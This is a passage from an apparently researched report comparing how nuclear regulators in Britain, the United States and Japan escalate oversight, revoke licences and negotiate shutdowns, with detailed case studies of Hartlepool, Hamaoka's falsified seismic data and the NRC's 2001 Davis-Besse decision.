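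The raised level did not stop the station from extending its life either. During 2025/26 ONR assessed how much graphite the reactor cores were losing and lifted a hold point, a stage that an operator may not pass without ONR's agreement, which allowed the station to run for longer. In July 2026 EDF announced that Hartlepool would generate until March 2030, two years later than planned, after a review that included the boilers, the graphite and the workforce (World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2026)). ONR had said in 2025 that it raised the level for reasons unrelated to an earlier extension. It treats the condition of the reactors and the quality of the management as separate questions, although an ageing plant depends heavily on the people who inspect and maintain it.

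On 18 March, six days before ONR announced the Hartlepool decision, its Chief Nuclear Inspector signed the papers revoking EDF's licence for Hunterston B in Scotland. The revocation was part of the site's transfer to a new operator, Nuclear Restoration Services, and was not a sanction (ONR, 2026).

### How sites return to routine

Other sites have moved back to routine attention. ONR reported that AWE Aldermaston, which works on Britain's nuclear warheads, did so in 2024/25, along with the Springfields fuel factory and Sellafield's physical security. Devonport Royal Dockyard, where the navy's nuclear submarines dock, followed in 2025/26. The table shows the status of ONR's main cases at the end of March 2026.

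| Site or company | Subject | Change during 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Hartlepool | Safety | Enhanced to significantly enhanced |
| Devonport | Safety | Enhanced to routine |
| Sellafield | Cyber security | Significantly enhanced to enhanced |
| Dounreay, a former reactor research site | Safety | Stayed at enhanced |
| Springfields | Cyber security | Stayed at enhanced |
| EDF's nuclear generation company | Cyber security | Stayed at significantly enhanced |

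ONR moved Devonport because its safety performance had shown sustained improvement, with stronger leadership, better internal checks and more effective control of work. Inspectors have to judge these qualities, and ONR gives no figures for them in its annual report. Its treatment of Sellafield's cyber security was easier to follow because it set seven outcomes that the company had to achieve. ONR assessed them in November 2025, lowered the level by one step, and agreed five more outcomes for the company to deliver over two years before a return to routine. An operator with such a list knows what it has to do, much as an American operator does under a confirmatory action letter.

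A site's return to routine supervision may cover only some of its problems. Springfields' return was among the successes of 2024/25, but a year later ONR was supervising the site closely for cyber security and expected it to leave enhanced attention during 2026.

ONR's own reporting on its commitments is a poor guide to whether closer supervision works. ONR had promised to agree an improvement strategy with EDF for Hartlepool and to monitor progress towards routine attention. Its annual report marks that commitment "complete" but also describes the station getting worse. The report marks the commitment on EDF's cyber security "complete" too, although the company stayed at the top level of attention. In both cases "complete" can only refer to ONR's own work, because the operators did not reach the result ONR wanted.

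### Judgement compared with colour codes

Hartlepool would probably have rated much better in the Action Matrix, because an injury from escaping oil or steam falls outside its cornerstones and would not normally move an American plant to another column. ONR could respond to a pattern of accidents and unkept promises before any of it endangered a reactor. This gives ONR an earlier warning if careless control of work eventually affects safety equipment too, as it did at Marlow Bay. If Hartlepool's problems stay confined to workplace safety, its place in the top level of supervision indicates little about the danger to the public.

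The colours also measure different things. ONR's inspection ratings grade how well an operator complies with a licence condition or a law, while the NRC's colours grade how much risk a deficiency added. ONR could therefore rate Hartlepool's management systems red and still consider the plant safe to run. A red finding in the United States would have sent the plant to Column 4, with a required letter and a public meeting. Bad management is less likely to receive a red finding from the NRC, which has to connect the failing to a risk, but the consequences are much greater when it does.

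Relying on judgement also makes the system harder to check from outside. In the United States, anyone can count a plant's open findings and work out its column. Hartlepool's neighbours can read ONR's reasons, but they can't reconstruct the decision or tell whether another station with the same record would have got the same level. Similar complaints led the NRC to adopt its colour codes. ONR tries to address these complaints by having directors compare the proposals, which should improve consistency between sites but doesn't help readers who can't see the drafts.

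ONR's decision to leave inspections unrated makes this worse. The decision is sensible in one respect, since a station short of time and skilled people may do better to repair its procedures than to prepare for another visit. But it leaves outsiders with fewer graded results for judging whether Hartlepool is improving, when those results matter most. ONR's inspectors may know more than before because they are on site more often, but ONR publishes less of what they know in a form that can be compared from year to year.

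American officials also use judgement to decide whether a plant belongs in Column 5, the top of the scale, but a plant placed there must stop running. ONR has no level above significantly enhanced attention and sets no date by which a site must leave that level. If an operator fails to improve there, ONR has to use its separate legal powers, and the attention level doesn't determine when it does so.

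## How often has a nuclear licence been revoked?

No case has come to light of an American regulator, either the NRC or its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, revoking a power reactor's operating licence for poor safety performance. No official statement that this has never happened has come to light either, so a case can't be ruled out. Regulators have revoked lesser nuclear licences. The NRC has revoked those of small companies that work with radioactive sources, and Japan revoked a fuel processor's licence after a fatal accident.

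### American reactors

The best official count is in the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*. Regulators issued 132 full-power operating licences under the traditional rules and cleared two more reactors to run under the newer combined licence. Of these 134 reactors, 40 had shut permanently by September 2024 and 94 could still run, so any reactor whose licence was revoked must be among the 40.

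The NRC's table of reactor shutdowns gives the year of each one but not the reason, and it has no column for revocations. This suggests that American reactors do not usually close because of revocation, but it doesn't rule out one or two cases, since the NRC might not have added a column for so few. The table also doesn't distinguish operators that gave up after a long dispute with the NRC from those whose plants no longer made money, so even a confirmed count of zero revocations would not show how many operators closed a plant under pressure.

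Adding up the number of operable reactors in each year gives roughly 5,100 reactor-years. If the NRC and its predecessor had revoked even one licence per thousand reactor-years, there would be about five cases, and somebody would probably have written about them.

Counting cases by searching for words such as "revoked" or "terminated" would give the wrong answer. The NRC's history mentions six combined licences that the agency later terminated, but none of those reactors ever ran. In Britain, ONR revoked the Hunterston B licence in March 2026 only because the site was moving to a new operator.

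The NRC came closest to taking back permission from working power reactors in February 2022, for reasons unrelated to safety performance. The commissioners reversed licence extensions already granted to two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and two at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, according to *Comments requested on Peach Bottom Atomic Power Stations License rollback*, a notice from the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Environmental groups had challenged the NRC's reviews, which relied on a general study of the environmental effects of licence renewal. The commissioners decided that the study did not cover extensions to 80 years, Power Magazine reported. None of the reactors had to stop running, but the decision affected how long they could operate in future decades.

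### Small companies that lost their licences

The NRC also licenses companies that own radioactive material but no reactor. Many do industrial radiography, in which a technician uses a strong radioactive source to photograph the inside of a weld and look for cracks. Careless work is dangerous because an unshielded source can cause severe burns.

The NRC revoked the licence of APINDE, a radiography company in Huntington, West Virginia, partly because agency investigators found that the company had submitted an inaccurate training certificate and inaccurate information about recent radiography experience, some of it in the original licence application. APINDE also had no qualified radiation safety officer, the person who makes sure staff handle radioactive sources safely. Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Revokes License of West Virginia Company* reproduces the agency's announcement.

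Another company lost its licence after the NRC found that it had wilfully broken the rules. The NRC's *Order revoking license following immediately effective 30-day suspension*, an older document that the agency released in its online archive in 2024, both suspended the licence at once and revoked it. The agency did not have to warn the company first because it found the violations wilful.

The NRC immediately suspended the licence of KTL Roudebush Testing, a Kansas City company, and demanded information from it (*EA-03-177*). It then revoked the licence (*KTL Roudebush Testing, Kansas City, MO; Order Revoking License*, Federal Register, 2005). The company used iridium-192 for radiography and also had portable gauges containing caesium-137 and americium-241.

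The NRC can revoke a licence quickly. In May 2010 it amended the licence of Mattingly Testing Services, a Montana radiography company, to name a new radiation safety officer. By 10 September it had published an order, *In the Matter of Mattingly Testing Services, Inc* (2010), revoking the licence with immediate effect. The licence had more than five years left to run.

The NRC's website gives no total for such revocations. Its index, *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees*, goes back to 1996 but puts orders that modify, suspend and revoke licences into one category, so a reader would have to open each order to count the revocations. That count would also miss revocations by the many states that license radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC.

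Revocation doesn't always end a small company's duties. In one case, summarised in the archive entry for the NRC's *Order revoking license*, radioactive contamination remained at the company's premises. The NRC revoked the licence but kept it in effect for that contamination until the agency gave written notice otherwise, and listed steps the company had to start taking after 30 days. This let the NRC withdraw permission to work while keeping the company responsible for the contamination. But a contaminated workshop needs far less care than a pool of used reactor fuel.

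### JCO and the Tokaimura accident

Japan has revoked the licence of a larger nuclear company, JCO, which ran a small plant in the village of Tokaimura that was preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. In September 1999 its workers put nearly eight times the permitted amount of uranium into a mixing tank. This set off an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction, or criticality, that continued on and off for 20 hours. Three workers received very high doses of radiation and two died, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*. The International Atomic Energy Agency blamed human error and serious breaches of safety principles.

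The Science and Technology Agency, which then regulated the plant, revoked JCO's licence on 28 March 2000, about six months after the accident (Nuke Info Tokyo, *News Watch*, 2000). Democracy Now!'s *Japan Withdraws Business License of Uranium Plant Operator* (2000) reported that no company had previously lost its licence under Japan's nuclear laws.

JCO still had to compensate victims, dispose of its remaining uranium and manage its waste after losing its licence (The Japan Times, *Science agency takes away JCO's license*, 2000). It was a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, which presumably made the government more confident that someone would pay. The village's mayor supported the revocation, which might have been harder for a mayor whose town depended on a power station for jobs and taxes.

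The JCO case is the best evidence that a government will revoke a significant nuclear licence on safety grounds, but it has limited relevance to operators whose safety is declining. The agency acted after people had been fatally injured, and closing the plant took no electricity off the grid.

### Refusing permission

A regulator can also keep a reactor from running by refusing a permission the operator doesn't yet have. The operator then has to persuade the regulator, whereas a regulator that revokes a licence has to justify taking it away.

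Refusals are rare too. The NRC denied a licence for Calvert Cliffs 3, a 1,500-megawatt reactor that UniStar Nuclear wanted to build in Maryland. Utility Dive reported that the NRC had denied only one commercial reactor licence before, and that denial was not upheld. The NRC refused UniStar because it belonged entirely to EDF, the French company that also runs Hartlepool, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts foreign control of reactors. It had not found that UniStar would run the plant badly.

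### Hamaoka

The case of Hamaoka, a coastal power station about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, comes closer to a judgement on an operator's conduct. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut the reactors in 2011 at the government's request after the Fukushima accident. To restart units 3 and 4, the company needed the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to confirm that they met Japan's new safety rules, and it applied for this in 2014 and 2015.

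Much of the review concerned the strongest earthquake shaking the plant had to withstand. Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. In fact, its staff had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments of earthquake shaking and found improper practices in at least 208.

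The committee described an operator that had been declining for a long time. The falsification had begun by 2012, and staff felt under pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Whistleblowers raised the problem in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns (World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026)).

The NRA missed the fraud in its own review. It had broadly approved the earthquake figures in September 2023, as The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reported, and began to investigate in February 2025 only after a whistleblower contacted it. Once Chubu admitted the falsification that December, the NRA suspended the review, while the government was pressing for more reactors to restart. The NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the conduct "outrageous" and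 said that the review would have to start again or that the NRA might reject the application (Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026)). In July 2026 the NRA announced that Chubu had tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began, according to Nippon.com's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

Chubu Electric itself withdrew its applications to restart the Hamaoka reactors. It announced this on 14 September 2026, along with the resignations of its president and chairman, and filed the papers later that month (Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*). The NRA's staff knew of no earlier case in which an operator had withdrawn an application because of its own misconduct, and said any new application would start from the beginning (Jiji Press' *中部電、さらなる困難直面＝再稼働計画、完全白紙化*).

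On 6 November, the industry ministry separately ordered Chubu to improve its operations (The Straits Times, *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*). Chubu submitted its plan on 26 November and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. It asked Satoru Katsuno, president at the time of the misconduct, to voluntarily return half of six months' pay (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)). None of these measures removed Chubu as the plant's operator, although false statements like Chubu's would be a ground for revocation in the United States.

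The effect on units 3 and 4 may still be close to that of a revocation. Japan lets operators run a reactor beyond 60 years to make up for time lost to safety reviews, but not for time lost through their own fault, so Jiji Press thought an extension for Hamaoka unlikely. Unit 3 is 39 years old and unit 4 is 33. The first review was unfinished after more than a decade. If a second took as long, unit 3 would be about 50 before it could restart, with perhaps ten years left to earn back the cost of new safety work.

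In October 2026 the Shizuoka District Court rejected a lawsuit in which 31 people, including local residents, had sought an injunction against running the Hamaoka reactors. The court reasoned that the suit had lost its purpose because the NRA was now unlikely to approve a restart, and it did not rule on whether the plant was safe (Jiji Press' *Court Finds Hamaoka Reactor Restart Unlikely after Scandal*).

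### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the company lost | Who acted | Reason | Producing power at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APINDE | Radiography licence | NRC | Inaccurate information; no qualified safety officer | No, it had no reactor |
| JCO, 2000 | Fuel-processing licence | Science and Technology Agency | Fatal criticality accident | No, it was a fuel plant |
| Turkey Point and Peach Bottom, 2022 | Licence extensions for four reactors | NRC commissioners | Inadequate environmental review | Yes, and the reactors kept running |
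| Calvert Cliffs 3 | Nothing it already had; the NRC refused a new licence | NRC | Foreign ownership | No, nobody had built it |
| Hamaoka 3 and 4, 2026 | Its chance of restarting under the existing applications | Chubu, after the NRA halted the review | Falsified earthquake data | No, shut since 2011 |

Only APINDE and JCO fit this report's definition of revocation, and neither ran a power reactor. In the one case that involved working reactors, the NRC was correcting its own environmental review, and the plants kept generating electricity.

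The revocations also rested on events that a regulator could date and prove, such as a false certificate or an accident, and never on a gradual loss of care like Marlow Bay's. The Hamaoka committee did find a bad culture that had lasted for years, but the NRA halted its review because of specific falsified data, which it learned about only because someone involved spoke up.

These cases are a small and uneven sample. Fatal accidents and large frauds are widely reported, but an order against a radiography company may be recorded only in an official archive, and other countries may have revoked licences without attracting attention abroad. Finding a few more radiography cases would not change this section's conclusions much, but finding even one working power reactor that lost its licence on safety grounds would change them considerably.

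## When have regulators ordered a shutdown, and when have they negotiated one?

A regulator can make a reactor stop without revoking its licence, either by issuing an order or by agreeing a date with the operator, usually with an order in prospect if the talks fail. American practice leans heavily towards agreement. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the NRC had ordered only one operating power plant to shut down in its first 28 years. In 2001, NRC staff drafted a shutdown order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, then dropped it in return for promises from the operator. Three months later, workers found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid.

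### Peach Bottom, 1987

The single order went to the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987, after the NRC discovered that control room staff were sleeping on duty. These staff monitor the reactor around the clock and respond first when something fails. The danger was clear without an engineering model, and the problem plainly could not wait until the next refuelling.

The plant kept its licence, and its two reactors were still running in 2022, when the NRC's commissioners reversed the licence extensions that the agency had granted the reactors.

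GAO counted orders that stopped a running plant, so its count presumably excludes cases in which an operator shut its reactor first and received an order afterwards, as in one of the NRC's hypothetical examples.

### Davis-Besse and the cracked nozzles

FirstEnergy ran Davis-Besse, a single reactor on Lake Erie about 20 miles from Toledo. The reactor's fuel sat in a steel vessel full of hot water at high pressure, under a bolted lid of carbon steel more than six inches thick. The water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes carbon steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lined the inside of the lid. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through the lid, and most held the equipment that moves the control rods.

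The alloy in these nozzles can crack. Cracks that run along a nozzle let water seep out, but cracks that run around it are more dangerous, because the pressure could shoot the broken nozzle out of the lid and the reactor would lose cooling water through the hole. In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks of the second kind. That August the NRC asked every operator of a similar reactor for information about its nozzles, and it identified twelve reactors whose nozzles had already cracked or were very likely to. It recommended that their operators inspect the nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting down, or explain why they could safely wait.

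By 1 November, the operators of ten of the twelve reactors had inspected them or agreed to inspect them. The NRC let D.C. Cook unit 2, in Michigan, run 19 days past the deadline because it had stood idle for part of the autumn. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, when it planned to refuel.

The fullest account of what followed is *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. FirstEnergy argued that its inspections of the lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000 showed the reactor was safe, but NRC staff found the photographs too poor to prove it. The company also told them an extra shutdown would be expensive, might reduce winter electricity supplies in north-west Ohio, and would expose inspectors to more radiation. Specialised inspection equipment was also scarce.

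### The draft order

The staff had strong circumstantial evidence. The company that made Davis-Besse's reactor had made six others still in operation. All six had cracked nozzles, and three had cracks of the dangerous kind. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had cracks and leaks too. The plant's licence forbade any leak from this part of the plant, so the operator was very likely violating it.

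The staff nevertheless believed that they couldn't order a shutdown for a leak they hadn't proved, and proving it required shutting down the reactor to look. GAO called this a Catch-22. The staff therefore based their draft order on a "potentially hazardous condition". The order would have modified the licence, not revoked it, by requiring FirstEnergy to shut down the reactor by 31 December and inspect the nozzles before restarting it.

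The head of the NRC's reactor office sent up the draft shutdown order on 16 November 2001 with a memorandum stating that "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured" without the inspections. The agency's lawyers had no objection. On 21 November the Executive Director for Operations told the commissioners that the staff intended to issue the order, which they could do no earlier than 29 November. The staff also had a two-page draft headed "NRC orders Davis-Besse to shut down by December 31", listed in an index of released papers, NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002).

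Around 27 November, on instructions from the head of the reactor office, a senior manager contacted the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company. The manager told him that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. By that afternoon the staff had a list. FirstEnergy offered to:

- shut down by 16 February 2002, six weeks earlier than it had planned;
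- inspect all the nozzles;
- run the reactor slightly cooler, at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, to slow any cracking;
- do less maintenance on backup safety systems while the reactor ran, so that they would be available in an emergency;
- train its staff further and assign a particular operator to start emergency cooling.

FirstEnergy told the NRC that it couldn't begin refuelling before 16 February because the new fuel would not arrive in time, so the reactor's shutdown date depended on when the fuel arrived.

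### The two votes

On 28 November, 12 to 16 NRC staff met for several hours to consider the offer. The associate director who had called the meeting asked them to choose between accepting it and going ahead with the order, and three people voted for the order. The associate director then asked a narrower question, whether anyone thought a nozzle would break off or some other serious event would happen before 16 February, and nobody did.

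The next day the head of the reactor office spoke to the three dissenters, who told him they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. He then decided to let the reactor run. He could decide this himself because the commissioners delegate the signing of such orders to the head of his office, and he informed the commissioners afterwards.

The second vote was a poor substitute for the first. A serious accident at a given reactor in any seven weeks is unlikely, even if the plant is badly run, so a regulator that asks only whether an accident is likely will almost never shut anything down. The NRC is supposed to ask whether it has reasonable assurance that the public is protected. The head of the office had concluded that he did not have that assurance in the draft order he forwarded twelve days earlier.

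### How the staff estimated the risk

The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so the staff used its guidance on licence changes. Under its five principles, a plant should meet current requirements, keep several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the equipment concerned. In mid-September the staff thought that Davis-Besse met only the principle on current requirements. By 30 November they told the commissioners' assistants that the only principle it clearly met was the one on risk, which they had considered unmet in September. Nobody had inspected the nozzles in the meantime, but the staff had changed their risk estimate and FirstEnergy had changed the measures it was offering.

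GAO reconstructed the calculation. The staff put the chance that a nozzle would break off at about 1 in 50 a year. They then took a figure from FirstEnergy, about 1 in 370, for the chance that the resulting loss of water would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 a year. For the seven extra weeks, the staff arrived at roughly 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000. (Seven weeks' share of the yearly figure is actually nearer 7 in a million.)

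The estimated risk of core damage at Davis-Besse from everything else was between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 15,150 a year, so on the staff's own figures the nozzles roughly doubled that risk. NRC guidance is generally to refuse a permanent change that adds 1 in 100,000 a year or more, and the nozzles added more than five times that. For a temporary relaxation the suggested limit is 1 in 2 million, and the estimate was ten times higher. NRC officials told GAO that the figure was acceptable because it applied for only seven weeks, and that the agency had accepted much higher risks elsewhere.

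The staff's brief public explanation was that "after considerable deliberation and increased management attention" they had enough information to justify running the reactor until February. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critique by the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS, quotes this explanation. NIRS also quotes an internal status report of 30 November, in which the staff acknowledged that the risk could exceed "normally accepted guidelines" but concluded that it would not be undue.

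GAO asked three engineering professors to check the estimate, and they found larger faults. The staff had left out corrosion of the lid and ignored cracks that run along a nozzle. They had also not calculated the estimate's uncertainty, which the professors thought was large enough to make the figure of questionable value. Officials disagreed about how much weight to give it. One thought the data insufficient and wanted the order issued. Others relied largely on the estimate, and another ignored it but still recommended accepting FirstEnergy's offer.

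FirstEnergy's other promises did little to reduce the risk. One NRC official dismissed them as "window dressing", because running the reactor seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would barely slow a crack. The staff did value the promise of an operator to start emergency cooling, but after approving the delay they learned that FirstEnergy meant to give this job to someone with other regular duties.

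### The hole in the lid

The reactor shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one was of the dangerous kind, and it had not gone all the way through. The staff had predicted about this much cracking, so they were right about the question they had considered.

On 5 March a machine that was repairing one of the nozzles unexpectedly turned. The nozzle had tilted against its neighbour because some of the steel that should have held it was missing. After clearing away the boric acid deposits, workers found a cavity 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. An NRC inspection team (2002) reported that the acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only the stainless lining, which was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick. The lining was not designed to hold pressure and had bulged by about an eighth of an inch. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost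 cooling water, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

The cavity had grown over several years, so the delay didn't create it, but the agreement let the damaged reactor run for seven more weeks. An order would probably have exposed the damage seven weeks earlier. But neither FirstEnergy nor the NRC had been looking for corrosion, and they found it because they were looking for cracks and a repair machine slipped.

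Corrosion products had collected on the air coolers and radiation filters near the reactor, and rust had come out of the inspection openings in the structure above the lid. NRC inspectors at the plant knew about some of these warning signs but didn't understand what they meant. The NRC also regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer during the years when the lid was probably corroding, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

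### The dispute over the owner's finances

In December 2002 the Inspector General concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had "in large part" driven the delay. Nine days later the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), calling the analysis "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" on every finding but one.

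| Inspector General's finding | Meserve's reply |
|---|---|
| Concern for FirstEnergy's finances largely drove the delay | The staff agreed to it only after concluding unanimously that it was safe |
| The staff chose 31 December for practical reasons and then couldn't defend it | The NRC had always let operators make a case for a later date |
| The staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant | The draft order didn't depend on absolute proof |
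| The head of the reactor office told investigators that he had never meant to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis | No senior official remembered him raising such doubts, and the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy hadn't justified a later date |
| The staff didn't fully understand FirstEnergy's promises or write down their reasons | Partly correct |

There is strong evidence that the staff considered costs. They chose the 31 December deadline partly to give operators time to avoid undue expense. On 5 November, eleven days before the draft order was submitted, a staff member sent an e-mail headed "Davis-Besse Shutdown Costs". That month, the head of the reactor office discussed the company's finances with its president. He saw nothing wrong in this, and told the Inspector General that the NRC should consider the "business case" when it can do so and still maintain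 safety.

Meserve and the Inspector General disagreed less than either suggested. If both dates were safe enough, cost was a sensible basis for choosing and clearly favoured the later one. Whether the decision was sound therefore depends on whether the staff had shown that seven more weeks were safe enough, and their own estimate was above the NRC's limits. Meserve called the likelihood of an accident "acceptably small" but didn't address those limits. GAO later searched the NRC's records and found nothing to support or refute the Inspector General's view of the motive.

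Meserve also complained that critics were judging the staff by a hole that nobody knew about. This is partly fair, since the Inspector General hadn't examined the causes of the corrosion. However, GAO's professors thought the staff should have expected corrosion. The industry had tested boric acid on steel, and French regulators had dealt with the problem for years. In a 1994 internal memo, the NRC itself had recognised that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but it put the problem aside because the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous.

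The two sides also didn't settle whether the order was a bluff. If the head of the reactor office never meant to sign it, he got an earlier shutdown with an empty threat. FirstEnergy couldn't know whether he meant to sign, and it made its offer within hours of the call.

### GAO's findings on the decision process

Congress's auditors reported in May 2004 that the process behind the NRC's decision to let the reactor run "lacks credibility". They couldn't judge whether the decision itself was wrong because the NRC had kept so few records. It had no minutes of the meeting where it made the decision. In December 2001 the NRC had promised FirstEnergy a written assessment, which it sent a year later.

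GAO's other main complaint was that NRC staff had no rules for deciding when to shut a plant. The guidance they borrowed didn't explain how to weigh its five principles against each other or what to do if a plant failed some of them, so a plant could fail four of the five and keep running. GAO recommended specific guidance on shutdowns, but the NRC rejected the idea, saying it already had enough. Under today's Action Matrix, a reactor still enters Column 5, where it may not run, when officials judge that they no longer have reasonable assurance of safety. Staff had to make much the same judgement in 2001.

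### Two years idle

On 13 March 2002, a week after FirstEnergy reported the cavity, the NRC sent the company a confirmatory action letter. The listed actions included obtaining NRC approval before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy had to repair the damage and then convince the NRC panel overseeing the plant under the 0350 process that its management had improved.

The shutdown lasted longer than the lid repair required. The NRC had found many signs that FirstEnergy put production ahead of safety. Mainly because of cost, the company had spent more than a decade postponing a modification that would have let its staff see the lid properly, so they had to inspect it through openings of five inches by seven. During refuelling stops, the restart schedule had determined how much boric acid they removed. In February 2004 the NRC still doubted that the company's reforms would last, which helped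 delay the restart.

The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, on condition that FirstEnergy commission an independent assessment of its safety culture every year for five years. The reactor had been idle for just over two years, and ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine* put the cost at $600 million.

### Penalties on the company and its staff

More than a year after the restart, on 21 April 2005, the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history (NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005)). According to NRC's *Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2005), the main violation was that the company failed to carry out its own programmes for controlling acid corrosion and fixing known faults. The NRC proposed $5 million for restarting the reactor in May 2000 without cleaning and inspecting the lid as required, and $450,000 for giving it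 bad information about that work. FirstEnergy paid in September.

In January 2006 the company also agreed to pay $28 million in a criminal case over its false statements (Toledo Blade, *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying*, 2006). The two payments together came to less than 6 per cent of the cost of the outage, so losing the use of the plant was a much heavier penalty for the owner than anything the NRC or a prosecutor imposed.

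The NRC banned five former employees from work that it regulates:

| Person | Job at Davis-Besse | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Siemaszko | Engineer once in charge of inspecting the lid | Five years, from April 2005 |
| David Geisen | Manager of design engineering | Five years, from January 2006 |
| Dale Miller | Compliance supervisor | Five years, from January 2006 |
| Steven Moffitt | Technical services director | Five years, from January 2006 |
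| Prasoon Goyal | Senior design engineer | One year, from January 2006 |

The NRC accused Siemaszko of deliberately giving incomplete and inaccurate information about removing the acid deposits. He claimed company officials had ignored his requests for more maintenance. Later that January, a federal indictment named Geisen and two others. Prosecutors didn't charge Goyal, who agreed to help them.

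Geisen contested his ban, and *David Geisen's Motion to Compel the Production* (Hibey, McAleer and colleagues, 2006), filed by his lawyers, shows how slowly the NRC acted. The NRC's main evidence against him was an investigators' report dated 22 August 2003. The agency approved the restart seven months after that report and banned Geisen more than two years after it. By then he had spent about three years as a nuclear engineering supervisor at Kewaunee, a plant in Wisconsin. If he was unfit to work in the industry, the NRC let him stay in it for years after it had its main evidence.

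FirstEnergy kept its licence even though the NRC had fined it for material false statements and for breaches of the regulations, both of which are grounds for revocation. In the January 2006 notice of Geisen's ban, the NRC wrote that the company "holds License No. NPF–3" and could operate Davis-Besse under it.

### Why the NRC ordered one shutdown and negotiated another

Peach Bottom, D.C. Cook and Davis-Besse suggest that the NRC orders a shutdown when it has already seen the failure, and negotiates one when the failure is probable but hidden. Three cases from one regulator are too few to prove a rule. Suppose inspectors found the night shift asleep in the Marlow Bay control room. The NRC could order a shutdown the next day. If inspectors instead suspected that vibration from the misaligned pump had cracked a pipe they couldn't reach, because similar pumps had cracked pipes elsewhere, the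 operator could probably negotiate a date.

The law doesn't require this difference. The NRC's lawyers accepted a draft order based on a probable hazard, and Meserve insisted that the agency didn't need absolute proof. But a slowly growing danger makes any deadline hard to defend. The commissioners' assistants asked the staff why a reactor that was safe on 31 December would be unsafe on 5 January, and the staff had no good answer, because the risk on the two days is almost the same. An operator can make this argument against any date, and again when the next one arrives. The staff would have been in a stronger position if they had required FirstEnergy to justify each further week of operation, instead of trying to justify the deadline themselves.

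Officials also disliked the publicity of an order. They told the Inspector General that it would give the operator a "black eye", could affect its financial rating, and would weaken confidence in the nuclear industry. These harms would occur whether or not the plant was dangerous, so they give regulators a reason to negotiate even in serious cases.

The number of plants involved matters too. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC told the operators of 68 similar reactors to look for the same damage. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Robert Card, then the US energy undersecretary, told reporters that losing half the country's reactors for six months would almost double its need for natural gas, which he considered impossible to meet. During the checks, an NRC spokeswoman said they had turned up no surprises.

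Negotiation has advantages. Ten of the twelve highest-risk reactors met the NRC's deadline and the other two had shut down by mid-February, all without an order or a hearing. An order would have given FirstEnergy the right to a hearing, where its lawyers could have challenged the 31 December date before a judge.

The agreement at Davis-Besse had drawbacks beyond the seven weeks of extra risk. An order has to set out its facts and reasons, which other people can then check, but the agreement left almost no record. The NRC also had to rely on information from FirstEnergy, which wanted to keep the reactor running. The company's case rested largely on its past inspections of the reactor lid, including the one in 2000, and it later paid a fine for misinforming the NRC about that year's work.

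The confirmatory action letter of March 2002 was also an agreement, and it kept Davis-Besse shut for two years. The reactor had already stopped and FirstEnergy needed the NRC's approval to restart it, so each month of delay cost the company money. In November 2001 the reactor was still running, so FirstEnergy kept earning money from it for as long as the discussion lasted.

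## Do plants under the heaviest oversight recover?

Most plants recover, at least by the regulator's own measure. Since the NRC introduced the Action Matrix in 2000, at least twelve American reactors have entered Column 4 or the 0350 process for plants shut over poor performance. Nine still run, and all nine were in Column 1 for 2025. The other three have closed. It is much harder to tell whether the oversight caused the recoveries. An owner in trouble may also change managers or spend more, and plants singled out at their worst tend to look better later even without any intervention.

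### Twelve reactors

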